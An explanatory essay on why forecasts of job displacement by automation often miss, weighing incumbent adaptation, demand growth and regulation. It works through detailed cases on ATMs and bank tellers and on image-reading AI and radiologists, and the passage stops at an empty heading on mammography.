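# Incumbent adaptation and failed forecasts of displacement by automation

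## What does a displacement forecast claim, and what does it leave out?

Technological displacement happens when a machine or program takes over work that people or older businesses relied on for income, eliminating their jobs, firms or sales. A displacement forecast is a claim that a new technology will eliminate most of the jobs, firms or sales in an occupation or sector by a given year.

Each wave of computing has brought forecasts that machines would displace workers. In the 1950s and 1960s, some observers expected computers and factory automation to cause massive job losses. Congress held hearings and a presidential commission investigated. Interest faded after growth picked up and unemployment fell to 3.5 percent, according to Michael Handel (2022), writing for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Later forecasts said that cash machines would replace bank tellers, online shops would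 replace high-street ones, and image-reading AI would replace radiologists. The most quoted figure comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in the 2010s that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk of automation within about two decades.

### The usual chain of inference

Most of these forecasts reason that a machine can do a task more cheaply than the present worker or firm, so buyers will switch to it, and the jobs or firms that depended on the task will disappear. Each step sounds plausible, but each assumes that the incumbents do nothing. An incumbent here is a firm, profession or organised workforce that already serves a market when the technology arrives, such as a bank, a country's radiologists or a dockers' union.

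Employers change the tasks that make up a job, and a forecast leaves this out when it goes from "a machine can do the task" to "a machine can do the job." When software takes over document review in a law firm, the staff may spend the time on other work, some of it new, and the firm may employ as many people as before. Handel describes the belief that there is only so much work to do within an occupation as a "lump of labor" fallacy. Jobs grouped under one title can also involve different work. Some estimates of the jobs at risk from self-driving trucks use a category of three million American drivers, but only 1.7 million of them drive heavy trucks, and some of those drive cement mixers around town.

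Forecasters usually compare the machine's cost with that of the incumbent's old way of working, as though only a newcomer could buy the machine. Incumbents can often buy it too, and they may already own what economists call complementary assets, which are the things a technology needs to earn money, such as branches, licences, brands and customer relationships. A cheap machine lowers an incumbent's costs if the firm uses it, and is a threat only if the firm cannot or will not.

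Buyers switch less readily than a price comparison suggests. Robo-advisors, apps that give automated investment advice, have competed with human financial advisers for years. Yet Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, cite a survey in which only 5.9 percent of the apps' users were in their sixties or older, and older people have larger savings and more complicated affairs. An incumbent can strengthen buyers' reluctance to switch by cutting its price, bundling the new service with the old one, or persuading a regulator that a human should stay involved.

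The forecast's last step, from lost business to lost jobs, assumes that customers will want the same amount of the service as before. They may want more once it is cheaper or faster, and producing more takes workers. This is called the scale effect, and its strength depends partly on pass-through and the price elasticity of demand. Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as a lower price. For example, a bank that saves a dollar on a transaction and cuts its fee by forty cents passes through 40 percent. Price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by one percent. If firms keep the savings, or customers already have all the service they want, demand grows little and the forecast's last step holds up well. But if prices drop and people buy a great deal more, an occupation can grow even though each unit of output takes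 less labour.

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan, rejects the idea that banks keep the savings from automation. If they had, he said in The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*, "our margins would be 80 percent today because of computerisation". The figure is rhetoric from an interested party, but prices do ordinarily fall when competitors buy the same computers.

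Scale effects can also end. Partly automated warehouses may lower retail prices and expand online shopping so much that total warehouse employment rises even though each building needs fewer workers. Handel points out that once online shopping stops growing while automation continues, growth no longer offsets the job losses. A forecaster who omits scale effects and job redefinition is assuming that substitution will outweigh them, which is sometimes correct.

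### What incumbents do instead

Incumbents respond to automation in three ways. Absorption means adopting the technology in their own business by building, buying or licensing it. Reorganisation means changing what their workers, sites or products do once machines handle some of the tasks. Political defence means using law, licensing, lobbying or labour contracts to delay or shape automation, for instance through a rule that only a licensed doctor may sign a report on a scan, or a contract that fixes crew size.

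Banks are current examples of absorption and reorganisation. Bank of America earned $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank had shed 1,000 jobs through attrition by "eliminating work and applying technology". The Miami Herald reported that by "technology" he meant AI. Dimon said that AI had already removed 30 to 40 percent of the jobs in some divisions of JPMorgan, and that the bank had offered most of those affected other posts in the firm.

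When a forecast predicts that automation will displace an incumbent, it matters whether the incumbent is a firm or an occupation. A bank that buys software and lets its back office shrink has adapted very well, but its clerks have been displaced. Adopting the technology tends to save firms, and it may save or eliminate jobs, depending on what the firm does next. Political resistance more often comes from the workforce or the profession, whose members cannot simply buy the machine and carry on. Evidence that incumbents adapted is therefore a good reason to doubt that a firm will vanish, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an occupation will.

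### The unit of the forecast

A forecast needs to specify the unit that the technology will displace, which can be a task, an occupation, a firm or a whole sector. A single bank can illustrate the differences among the four.

Tellers count cash, take in cheques, order bank cards, answer questions about accounts and sometimes steer customers towards loans. Phones and machines have already displaced tellers from many of these tasks, and newer cash machines can issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes. For the occupation as a whole, BLS's *Tellers* projects that the number of jobs in the United States will fall 13 percent, from 339,200 in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035, while total employment grows 3 percent. BLS still expects about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace tellers who retire or move to other work.

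Charlie Scharf, chief executive of Wells Fargo, which employs tellers, told analysts in April 2026 that the bank had reduced its headcount for 23 quarters in a row, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Banks Cut 5000 Jobs Even as They Notched Record Profits* (2026). Six months later the bank reported a quarterly profit of $5.95 billion, up from $5.59 billion a year before. Automation may not be the reason for the gain, which *Wells Fargo profit rises on robust loan growth, interest income* (Shetti, 2026) attributes to more lending and higher interest income after the Federal Reserve lifted a cap on the bank's assets. The headcount figures also don't separate tellers from other staff. The case does show that a bank can employ fewer people year after year and prosper.

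The sector also prospered. Federally insured American banks earned $295.6 billion in 2025, 10.2 percent more than in 2024, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile*. In August, the FDIC (2026) reported that they earned $90.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. The number of insured institutions fell from 4,336 to 4,238 between the two reports, though mergers could explain this as easily as automation. A forecast that "banking" will decline needs to specify whether that means profits, institutions, branches or staff, because these did not all move the same way in 2026.

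Units can also sit inside one another, so jobs can fall in a division while they rise across the company. JPMorgan made deep cuts in some divisions but was one of two large banks that added staff in the first quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Cut 5,000 Jobs in Most Profitable Quarter* (2026). A reporter could accurately describe job losses in one of those divisions or job growth at the bank as a whole.

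### Exposure and displacement

The most common mistake in this field is to shift from exposure to displacement partway through an argument. Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could perform, while displacement is the loss of jobs. Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of jobs were at risk, which is a kind of exposure, but readers soon took the figure for a prediction of job losses. Even Handel, a careful critic, tests it as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall by 47 percent in 20 years.

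The first reason exposure may not lead to displacement is that nobody uses the machine for the task. A widely used scale by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues gives a task a score of 1 if a large language model alone could at least double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. In *Labor market impacts* (March 2026), the AI company Anthropic compared these scores with records of how people used its model Claude at work. In computing and mathematical occupations, models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but actual use covered 33 percent. Eloundou's team had rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic found no sign of Claude doing it. Anthropic generally attributes such gaps to the limits of the models, legal constraints, missing software and the need for a human check. The 33 percent figure somewhat understates all AI use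 because it leaves out rival products, and it will soon be out of date.

AI use, in turn, does not necessarily reduce employment. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) uses separate numbers for the share of work time that people spend with AI and the change in employment per unit of that time. Workers report that generative AI saves them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. If employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, average employment would fall by about that much. This is far below 94 percent, though it is a self-reported average and will rise if use does.

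How exposure is spread across a job also matters. A worker whose exposed tasks are few and distinct can hand them to a machine and spend the day on the rest, but a worker whose tasks are all highly exposed has no other work in the job to move to. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses the label "Displacement roles" only for jobs of the second kind.

Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico found that when researchers use language models to help score occupations' exposure to AI, the scores vary substantially with the choice of model, as Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* reports. An occupation may therefore rank near the top partly because of which model was used.

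Exposure can still be useful as a warning. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job displacement across the economy. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The economist Gad Levanon argues that exposure rankings overstate how soon machines will take over most professional work, and present the automation of its routine, easily codified parts as a future risk when it has already happened.

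### Five explanations for a miss

When the date passes and the tellers or the radiologists are still at work, five explanations compete for the credit.

| Explanation | What happened | What the record should show |
|---|---|---|
| The technology fell short | The machine did the task badly, or did it well only in tests | Little use even where price and law allow it |
| Demand grew | Customers bought so much more that the remaining work needed as many people | Output rising at least as fast as output per worker |
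| Rules stood in the way | Law, licensing or a contract kept out a machine that worked, or kept a person beside it | Faster adoption where rules are looser |
| Incumbents adapted | Established firms or professions took up the technology and changed the work | Incumbents among the adopters, and job contents changing |
| The forecast was early | Displacement came after the date | Numbers that hold for years and then fall |

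These explanations overlap, and most cases will need more than one. Demand can grow because the population grows or because an incumbent passes its savings on to customers, and only the second results from strategy. Similarly, a safety law that predates the machine is an outside obstacle, but a rule that a profession lobbied for to slow the machine is also a political defence by incumbents. Outside factors mostly explain why driverless lorries have not displaced drivers. Machovec and colleagues report that in the 2010s BLS staff made no allowance for driverless lorries in their projections, because they judged that regulation and public safety would slow adoption, and that the number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2012 to more than 2.2 million in 2023. They also describe autonomous trucking as still under development, so the technology's limits are part of the explanation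 too.

"Early" is the hardest of the five to pin down, because a forecaster can always use it to excuse a failed prediction. But some forecasts really are early. The number of people working as word processors and typists in the United States fell by 80 percent between 1999 and 2018, a decline that Handel traces to the spread of small computers from the early 1980s. Someone who predicted in 1985 that typists would be gone by 1995 understood the technology but was wrong about the date.

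### How to grade a forecast

A forecast should therefore be graded separately on direction, size, date and unit, because a single verdict of right or wrong hides most of what we can learn from its errors.

Forecasters who rely on the past can underestimate displacement, just as enthusiasts can overestimate it. Photographic process workers, who developed film, are an example. In the early 2000s BLS had no historical data showing a decline in the occupation, but digital cameras were plainly about to replace film, so its staff adjusted their models by hand and projected a 23.6 percent fall in employment from 2004 to 2014. Employment fell 67 percent over that decade, from 86,300 to 28,800, and was down to 9,200 by 2023. The projection got the occupation, the direction and the decade right, but it greatly underestimated the size of the decline.

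A forecast's score for size depends on the comparison used to measure the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured a 19 percent shortfall in employment for young workers in exposed jobs relative to less exposed workers of the same age, but employment in the exposed jobs need not have fallen by 19 percent. If people who lose those jobs move into less exposed ones, the gap widens even though no more jobs are lost.

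The unit used to score a forecast can change the whole result. BLS projected that the number of computer programmers would fall by 2.9 percent between 2008 and 2018, but it fell by 41.3 percent. Over the same decade, the number of applications software engineers rose by 83.4 percent, according to Handel's tables. The forecast "Automation and offshoring will hollow out programming" would score high for programmers and very low for applications software engineers, although many outsiders could not tell the two jobs apart.

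Some published numbers come with conditions that anyone grading them has to read first. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the agency's projections describe what would happen if certain assumptions held, one of which is that technology progresses at about its historical pace. BLS does not offer these projections as forecasts. It adjusts them for new technologies only when the evidence is convincing, and it acknowledges that recent developments in AI have raised the prospect of faster progress than in the past. Its figure of 294,500 tellers in 2035 depends on the assumption about historical pace.

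## Why did cash machines not empty bank branches, and why did teller jobs fall later?

Cash machines, or automated teller machines (ATMs), reached American banks at the end of the 1960s, and their makers expected them to do nearly all of a teller's work. Don Wetzel, chief planner at Docutel, had the idea while standing in line at a bank, and told colleagues that a machine could handle "at least 90 percent" of a teller's transactions, according to Invention & Technology's *Dollars Ex Machina*. When Chase Manhattan opened a site in Grand Central Terminal with machines in place of tellers, a New York Daily News reporter wrote that the white-shirted teller seemed "a vestige of a past era".

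Wetzel's 90 percent was a share of tasks. A forecast about jobs, that ATMs would replace up to 75 percent of tellers, appears on the blog of MX (2020), a banking technology vendor, which attributes it to a 1973 New York Times article. MX does not name the experts who made the estimate or give the year by which they expected the jobs to go, so it is unclear when the forecast failed. But far fewer than three quarters of tellers had lost their jobs by 2010.

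### The first machines

Citibank made the first big commitment to cash machines in 1977. Its parent company, Citigroup, recounts that no supplier could provide machines that customers could use easily, so the bank built its own hardware and software and launched the system at a branch in Queens. By the end of the year, every New York branch had at least two machines. Customers were slow to take to them. The blogger David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, quotes a New York Times report that most people at one Queens branch preferred to wait a few moments for a teller. But Citibank had reason to persist, because a transaction cost it 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 at the counter.

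Banks also wanted cash machines for reasons other than cutting staff. Citibank's share of New York City retail deposits rose from 4 percent in 1977 to 13.4 percent in 1988, which Banker and Kauffman (1989), in *Quantifying the Business Value of Information Technology*, link to its ATMs and their marketing. Banker and Kauffman studied the machines of a large Pennsylvania bank and looked for value in deposits won from rivals, fees from other banks' customers and extra service, as well as in saved labour. Much of the machines' late-night work was work that no bank would have paid a teller to do, and Banker and Kauffman expected ATMs to displace tellers directly only in some situations.

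ATM adoption took well over a decade. By 1985 banks had spent about $1.5 billion on the machines and were still running sweepstakes that customers could enter only at an ATM. One Bank of America branch manager handed out $5 bills along the queue to coax customers into using the machines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banks Renew Effort to Quell Consumers' Aversion to ATMs*.

### More branches, fewer tellers in each

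The best-known account is in the economist James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). According to his data, as econlife (2015) reports them, the United States went from 60,000 ATMs in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000. Bessen argues that ATMs made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches to compete for market share. The average urban branch went from 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent.

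These figures imply that urban teller employment fell slightly rather than staying stable. A group of banks with 1,000 urban branches and 20 tellers in each would have employed 20,000 tellers in 1988. By 2004 it would have had 1,430 branches with 13 tellers in each, or 18,590 tellers, a fall of 7 percent. Without the new branches it would have needed only 13,000 tellers, so opening them offset about four fifths of the loss. Oks puts the starting figure at 21 tellers per branch, which makes the fall 11 percent.

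Branch growth outside the cities most likely made up the rest. The Federal Reserve's *Households' Access to and Use of Electronic Banking, 1989-2007* gives 47,000 bank branches nationwide in 1988 and 71,000 in 2004, a rise of 51 percent. A 54 percent rise would fully offset a 35 percent cut in tellers per branch. If staffing fell as steeply in small towns as in cities, national teller employment would have dropped by only about 2 percent, which is well within the error of these counts. Tellers at credit unions and savings institutions may also account for some of the gap.

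Dividing Bessen's national teller numbers by the Federal Reserve's branch numbers gives about 11 tellers per branch in 1985 and 8 in 2002, far fewer than Bessen's figures of 20 and 13 for urban branches. Lawrence Radecki's *Potential Employment Effects of the Restructuring of Retail Banking* (1997) also suggests that Bessen's urban branches were unusually large. It assumed that a conventional branch had twelve full-time-equivalent employees, including tellers, loan officers and the manager.

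The split also depends on how one counts branches. A 2004 Fortune article, quoted in the blog post *Banking sector* (2004), gave figures of 58,000 branches and 484,000 tellers in 1985, and close to 75,000 branches and 539,000 tellers in 2004.

| Figures | Branches | Tellers per branch | Tellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban branches, 1988–2004 (Bessen) | +43% | −35% | −7% |
| All branches, 1985–2002 (Bessen's tellers, Federal Reserve branches) | +52% | −31% | +5% |
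| All branches, 1985–2004 (Fortune, in *Banking sector*) | +29% | −14% | +11% |

Every row has more branches and fewer tellers per branch, so Bessen is right about the direction of the change, but the size of the cash machines' effect is much less certain.

Some of the growth in bank branches may have come from banks taking over the offices of thrifts, which are savings institutions. Each takeover would add to the count of bank offices, even though the office and its tellers were already there. Between 1988 and 1996 the number of banking offices rose from 63,167 to 71,137, while the number of thrift offices fell from 22,743 to 10,241, according to Osterberg and Sterk (1997), in *Do More Banking Offices Mean More Banking Services?*. Together the two groups lost about 5 percent of their offices.

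### The machine or the law?

In the mid-1970s most American states still restricted where banks could open branches, and none let an out-of-state holding company buy a local bank. Most states began to relax these rules in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to Hayashi, Li and Wang (2017), in *Innovation, Deregulation, and the Life Cycle of a Financial Service Industry*. Bessen's article leaves out this change, but the economist Timothy Taylor, who writes the blog Conversable Economist, adds it to Bessen's explanation.

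The old limits had also made ATMs attractive. Oks points out that the law did not treat a machine as a branch, so a bank could install one where it could not open an office. Hayashi and colleagues describe the law as less settled, with the status of networks shared by several banks in doubt until the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1985. Morisi (1996) explains in *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* that Congress began phasing out the ceiling on the interest banks could pay depositors in 1980, and that banks then competed fiercely on rates and looked for ways to cut costs and attract customers. Because machines became cheaper at the same time as the law loosened, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

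Bessen's urban figures put bounds on the ATM's effect on teller jobs. If banks would have opened all the extra branches anyway once the law let them, they would have needed 43 percent more tellers by 2004 without ATMs, and the machines cut that number by 35 percent. If banks opened the extra branches only because ATMs had made them cheap, the machines eliminated just 7 percent of urban teller jobs. The true effect probably lies between the two, and under neither assumption did the ATM add teller jobs in the cities. The popular version of the story, in which the machine created as many jobs as it destroyed, is more optimistic. Both bounds also attribute the whole fall in tellers per branch to the ATM, although some of it came from new kinds of office. Supermarket branches typically had six staff where a conventional branch had twelve, according to Radecki.

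The timing suggests that the law and competition explain much of the growth in bank branches. According to Federal Reserve figures, banks added about 1,400 branches a year between 1988 and 1995 and about 1,600 a year between 1995 and 2004. Over the same periods, the number of ATMs rose by about 7,000 a year and then by about 29,000 a year. If cheap machines had been the main cause of new branches, branch openings should have sped up much more than they did.

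The number of cash machines is a poor measure of how much teller work they took over. Many of the later ones stood in shops, where owners could charge fees, and did not make branches cheaper to run. Banks began to add surcharges in 1996 and rushed to install more machines, and average monthly transactions per ATM fell from 6,876 in 1992 to 3,308 in 2002, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The number of machines quadrupled over that decade, while total transactions did not quite double.

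### From counting cash to selling

Bessen's second reason that teller jobs survived is that automation made tellers' remaining work more valuable. Banks wanted tellers to get to know their customers, especially small businesses, and to sell them profitable products. Scott Peters, a sales manager at the Cleveland bank KeyCorp, said in American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage* that the bank was trying to move tellers "into value-added services and away from the transactions". Ken Justice, an executive at PNC Bank, similarly told Marketplace (2017) that customers came in to talk about getting married, buying a house or retiring.

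People in the trade had expected tellers to move into selling. In 1996, economists, consultants and credit union executives surveyed by a trade paper agreed that there would be fewer tellers, with more responsibility and bigger paychecks, according to Credit Union Times (2009). They were right about the selling, but the job did not gain as much pay or responsibility as they had hoped. In May 2025 the median teller earned $43,030 a year, against $50,980 for all workers, according to BLS. The usual entry requirement is still a high school diploma, and new tellers get short training on the job. Tellers normally pass interested customers on to someone else.

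After machines took over dispensing cash, banks still had a reason to employ tellers, who could sell products to customers, but only while customers kept coming into branches.

### What the 1990s looked like at the time

Bessen compares the mid-1980s with the early 2000s, but economists writing between those dates saw employment falling. Ben Craig wrote in *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 1997) that banking employment had "dropped considerably in the last decade" while the industry grew strongly. The online book *Moths to the Flame* puts the loss at almost 180,000 tellers between 1983 and 1993, over a third of the total.

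Researchers disagreed about the cause of the decline. Morisi, writing for BLS, argued that bank failures and mergers had contributed and that ATMs might have. A Cleveland Fed study, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), attributed very little of the fall to acquisitions and found that technology explained it only at large banks. That would make sense if large banks bought the machines first, or if only they had enough routine work to make automation profitable.

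These accounts are partly compatible with Bessen's. In a footnote to another 2015 paper, *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen accepts that total bank employment fell during the savings and loan crisis and through the 1990s before growing again. Teller numbers could have fallen and recovered between his two similar figures, which are seventeen years apart. A fall of more than a third is harder to reconcile with those figures, because it would leave about 350,000 tellers in 1993, and the number would have had to rise by half in nine years to reach his 527,000. The 350,000 and 527,000 figures probably cover different sets of employers. Either way, Oks's statement that teller numbers never entered a prolonged decline between 1970 and 2010 looks too strong.

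Radecki's paper set out how the branch itself might shrink. Wells Fargo had announced that it would replace about 1,000 traditional branches in California with 250 traditional and 250 supermarket branches. Under Radecki's staffing assumptions, this would cut branch staff from 12,000 to 4,500, though he estimated more cautiously that a comparable plan might cut staff by half. Customers would telephone instead of visiting. KeyCorp's phone centres already had 609 staff, the same number that 51 branches would employ, and handled 39 million calls in 1995.

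Radecki offered a scenario rather than a dated forecast, and banks did the opposite for a decade, increasing their branches from 58,000 in 1996 to 79,000 in 2007. But Radecki had good reason to expect that banks would need fewer counters once customers could bank remotely. In 1997, banking remotely meant using a telephone or a home computer with a modem, and most people still had cheques to pay in.

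### The fall after 2010

Mixing counts of full-time tellers with counts of all tellers can exaggerate or hide the fall in teller jobs. Oks counts only full-time tellers, whose number fell by about half in twelve years, from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Counts that include part-time jobs are much higher. Brookings gives 472,000 for 2018, and the BLS figure for 2025 is 339,200, which is 28 percent lower. Comparing Oks's 2010 figure with the BLS figure for 2025 would wrongly suggest that teller employment had barely changed.

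Brookings also says that the number of tellers rose by more than 10 percent between 2000 and 2018, while Marketplace, citing BLS, reported in 2017 that more than 100,000 teller jobs had disappeared in a decade. Both can be true if the number rose until about 2007 and then fell. The number of full-time tellers was already falling when Bessen's article came out in 2015.

Whether America has more bank tellers now than when the ATM arrived depends on how they are counted. Vice-President J. D. Vance has said in an interview that it does, and Oks calls this wrong. Just under 300,000 people worked as tellers in 1970, according to Lewis (2026), in *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)*, a University of Michigan case study. The BLS figure for 2025 is higher, at 339,200, but Oks's figure for 2022, which covers only full-time tellers, is much lower, at 164,000. The 1970 figure may not define tellers in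 the same way as either of these. Tellers have certainly declined as a share of all American workers, though.

BLS expects teller jobs to fall further, to 294,500 in 2035, for two reasons. People who deposit cheques by phone don't visit the counter, so banks close branches. The remaining branches will need fewer tellers, partly because video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several sites.

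### Was it the iPhone?

Oks argues that the ATM and the smartphone affected tellers differently. The ATM took over tasks inside a branch that customers still had to visit, so banks still had a use for the people there. Banking apps gave customers little reason to visit, so banks no longer needed tellers to sell to them either. The number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has fallen by nearly 30 percent since. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Moynihan, its chief executive, called the iPhone a "game changer" that let customers carry a branch in their pockets.

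The dates roughly fit, and smartphones also replaced some use of ATMs. In American Bankers Association surveys, the share of customers who mainly used ATMs to manage their accounts fell from 17 percent in 2009 to 6 percent in 2017, the Atlanta columnist Matt Kempner reported.

The order of events is a problem for Oks, however. Brookings found slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007, yet on Oks's own figures the number of full-time tellers had by then dropped by 29 percent. For the first half of the decline, then, banks were mostly cutting full-time tellers per branch, and they closed branches in large numbers only later. This doesn't refute the smartphone explanation, because a bank with fewer customers coming in can cut tellers long before it closes the branch. But "the branch disappeared, and so did the teller" gets the sequence backwards.

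Other changes may also have contributed to the fall in teller jobs. Marketplace attributed the losses up to 2017 to new ATMs as well as mobile banking, so the older technology was still displacing tellers after the point when Oks says its effect had ended. Brookings notes that Congress made phone deposits easier in 2003 with the Check 21 Act. Aman Agarwal, a reader of Oks's essay, asked why home computers hadn't had the same effect, since online banking was already fairly common in 2005, and suggested that apps were more convenient and better at selling through alerts. The pandemic also pushed customers online. By Oks's account, teller numbers recovered slightly at the end of the 2010s, then collapsed in the Covid years and never came back. Phones probably made the fall possible, with much of it happening when it did because of the pandemic.

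Oks concludes from the case that technology rarely removes workers when it automates tasks within an existing way of working, but does when it makes that way of working unnecessary. He therefore expects AI to displace few workers while firms fit it into jobs designed for people, and many more once they organise work around it. Film developers fit the rule, since digital cameras replaced film. Lift operators don't, because buildings kept their lifts and machines took over the whole job. Bessen found that theirs was the only one of 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 census that automation had eliminated. Automation can therefore also remove workers by doing all their tasks, which the ATM never came close to doing for tellers.

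### The banks survived the phone

Smartphones could have made the old banks unnecessary as well as their branches, because new firms such as Revolut and Klarna offered financial services through apps without the cost of a branch network. But the large banks built their own apps, and most of their customers had no reason to leave. Oks, for example, still banks with Chase, although the branch in his home town where he used to pay in cheques closed in 2023 and is now a doctor's office.

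Branches, which had been among the banks' complementary assets, lost much of their value. The banks kept their licences, brands, deposits and customers' habits, and the app let them serve customers at lower cost. They had absorbed the ATM in the same way. As banks adapted in the 1990s, they opened more branches and gave tellers a new sales role. After 2010 they cut tellers and then branches. They adapted about equally well in both periods, but needed more teller counters only in the first.

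Bank of America cut its headcount from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. That total covers all staff, and the bank had other reasons to shrink after the financial crisis, so the cuts can't all be attributed to its banking app. Some work moved to software developers and customer service staff, but this did little for tellers who lacked the skills to develop software or didn't want to work in customer service.

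### Which explanation fits

Forecasts that cash machines would displace tellers were wrong before 2010 mostly because banks themselves wanted more branches, as they competed for deposits and the law let them expand. Growth in demand can run out, and in a 2016 column Bessen warned that it had done so in weaving, where automation first added jobs and later removed them.

Weak technology explains the slow start. Customers avoided the early machines, and no machine could sell a mortgage. But by 2002, Americans were using ATMs more than a billion times a month. Legal barriers explain very little. Limits on opening branches encouraged banks to install ATMs, and lifting those limits probably created more teller jobs than any law protected.

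Established banks survived because they adapted. Their adaptation also preserved teller jobs for perhaps twenty years, but then the same banks used the next technology to do without many of their tellers.

Full-time teller jobs fell by about half between 2010 and 2022. The 1973 forecast was therefore right about the direction, but it was some forty years early, and the fall is still short of the forecast 75 percent. The forecast may deserve some credit, but most of the fall came after the spread of a device that nobody in 1973 had in mind.

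## Why has image-reading AI not replaced radiologists?

Radiologists are doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. In the mid-2010s their work looked easier to automate than a bank teller's, because the images were already digital and neural networks had recently become very good at recognising what a picture shows.

### The forecasts

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, though "it might be ten years" (as quoted by the podcast Data Skeptic; other versions differ by a few words). He also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff "but hasn't yet looked down" (Quiroz-Gutierrez,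 *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*).

The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience for Hinton's remark and found the argument compelling at the time. He now separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do the diagnostic reading from the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about a task and lay within Hinton's expertise. Advice about the whole occupation follows from it only if reading is most of what radiologists do and the number of scans stays about the same.

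According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Evolution, Not Extinction*, Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health policy commentator, said machine learning meant that radiologists were "definitely out of a job in the next decade". He said this in 2017, so his forecast runs until 2027.

Hinton has since withdrawn the date of his forecast and some of the reasoning behind it. According to The Decoder, he told the New York Times in 2025 that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been right about the direction but wrong about the speed. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he called the forecast "a bad prediction" because cheaper reading leads to more scans and because he had misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and spent all day interpreting scans.

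Hinton still expects AI to end up reading nearly all scans, but says his five-year forecast was "way early". Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports his estimate that he was off by about a factor of three, which would move the date from 2021 to about 2031. Hinton doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer.

### Ten years later

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez in July 2026. Employers had 7,469 radiology jobs posted in May, and 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Residency programmes, which train new specialists, offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than in 2024, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

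The number of radiologists grew by only 10 percent in a decade, but training places limit how fast the profession can grow, so much of the extra demand has led to higher pay, unfilled posts and delays. The time outpatients wait for a radiologist to interpret their scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to a Neiman Health Policy Institute study cited in Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

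Following Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage much worse. At 1,208 training places a year, a five-year halt would have meant about 6,000 fewer new radiologists. The true figure would be somewhat lower because programmes offered fewer places in earlier years, but it would still be large compared with the 7,469 open jobs.

Some reports of a shortage are about radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than the radiologists in Hinton's forecast. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, says the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size.

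### What the software could do

Hinton's prediction about reading scans came partly true almost immediately. In 2017, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could classify a scan in under a second on a single consumer graphics chip.

Most radiology models, like CheXNet, look for one condition in one type of image. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Developers also concentrated on conditions with plenty of labelled images. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but a minority of American imaging.

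Models were also less accurate at hospitals other than the one that supplied their training data, by as much as 20 percentage points in some tests. This was partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently, and partly because of avoidable mistakes, such as fitting a model too closely to its training images. Developers often didn't check for the problem. Among the 2024 models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38 percent were tested on data from only one hospital. Training sets also tend to leave out blurry images and uncertain diagnoses, so models tend to perform better on cases that doctors already find easy. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labelled surgical staples as haemorrhages.

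False alarms also take time. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, says that detection and triage software "can slow radiology down" because someone has to check every finding it marks (Imaging Technology News, *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. Yet a 2024 investigation estimated that only 48 percent of radiologists used AI at all, and in a 2025 survey only 19 percent of respondents who had begun piloting or using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. Since the law already allowed these tools, their limited use suggests that many weren't very helpful.

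### Computer-aided mammography

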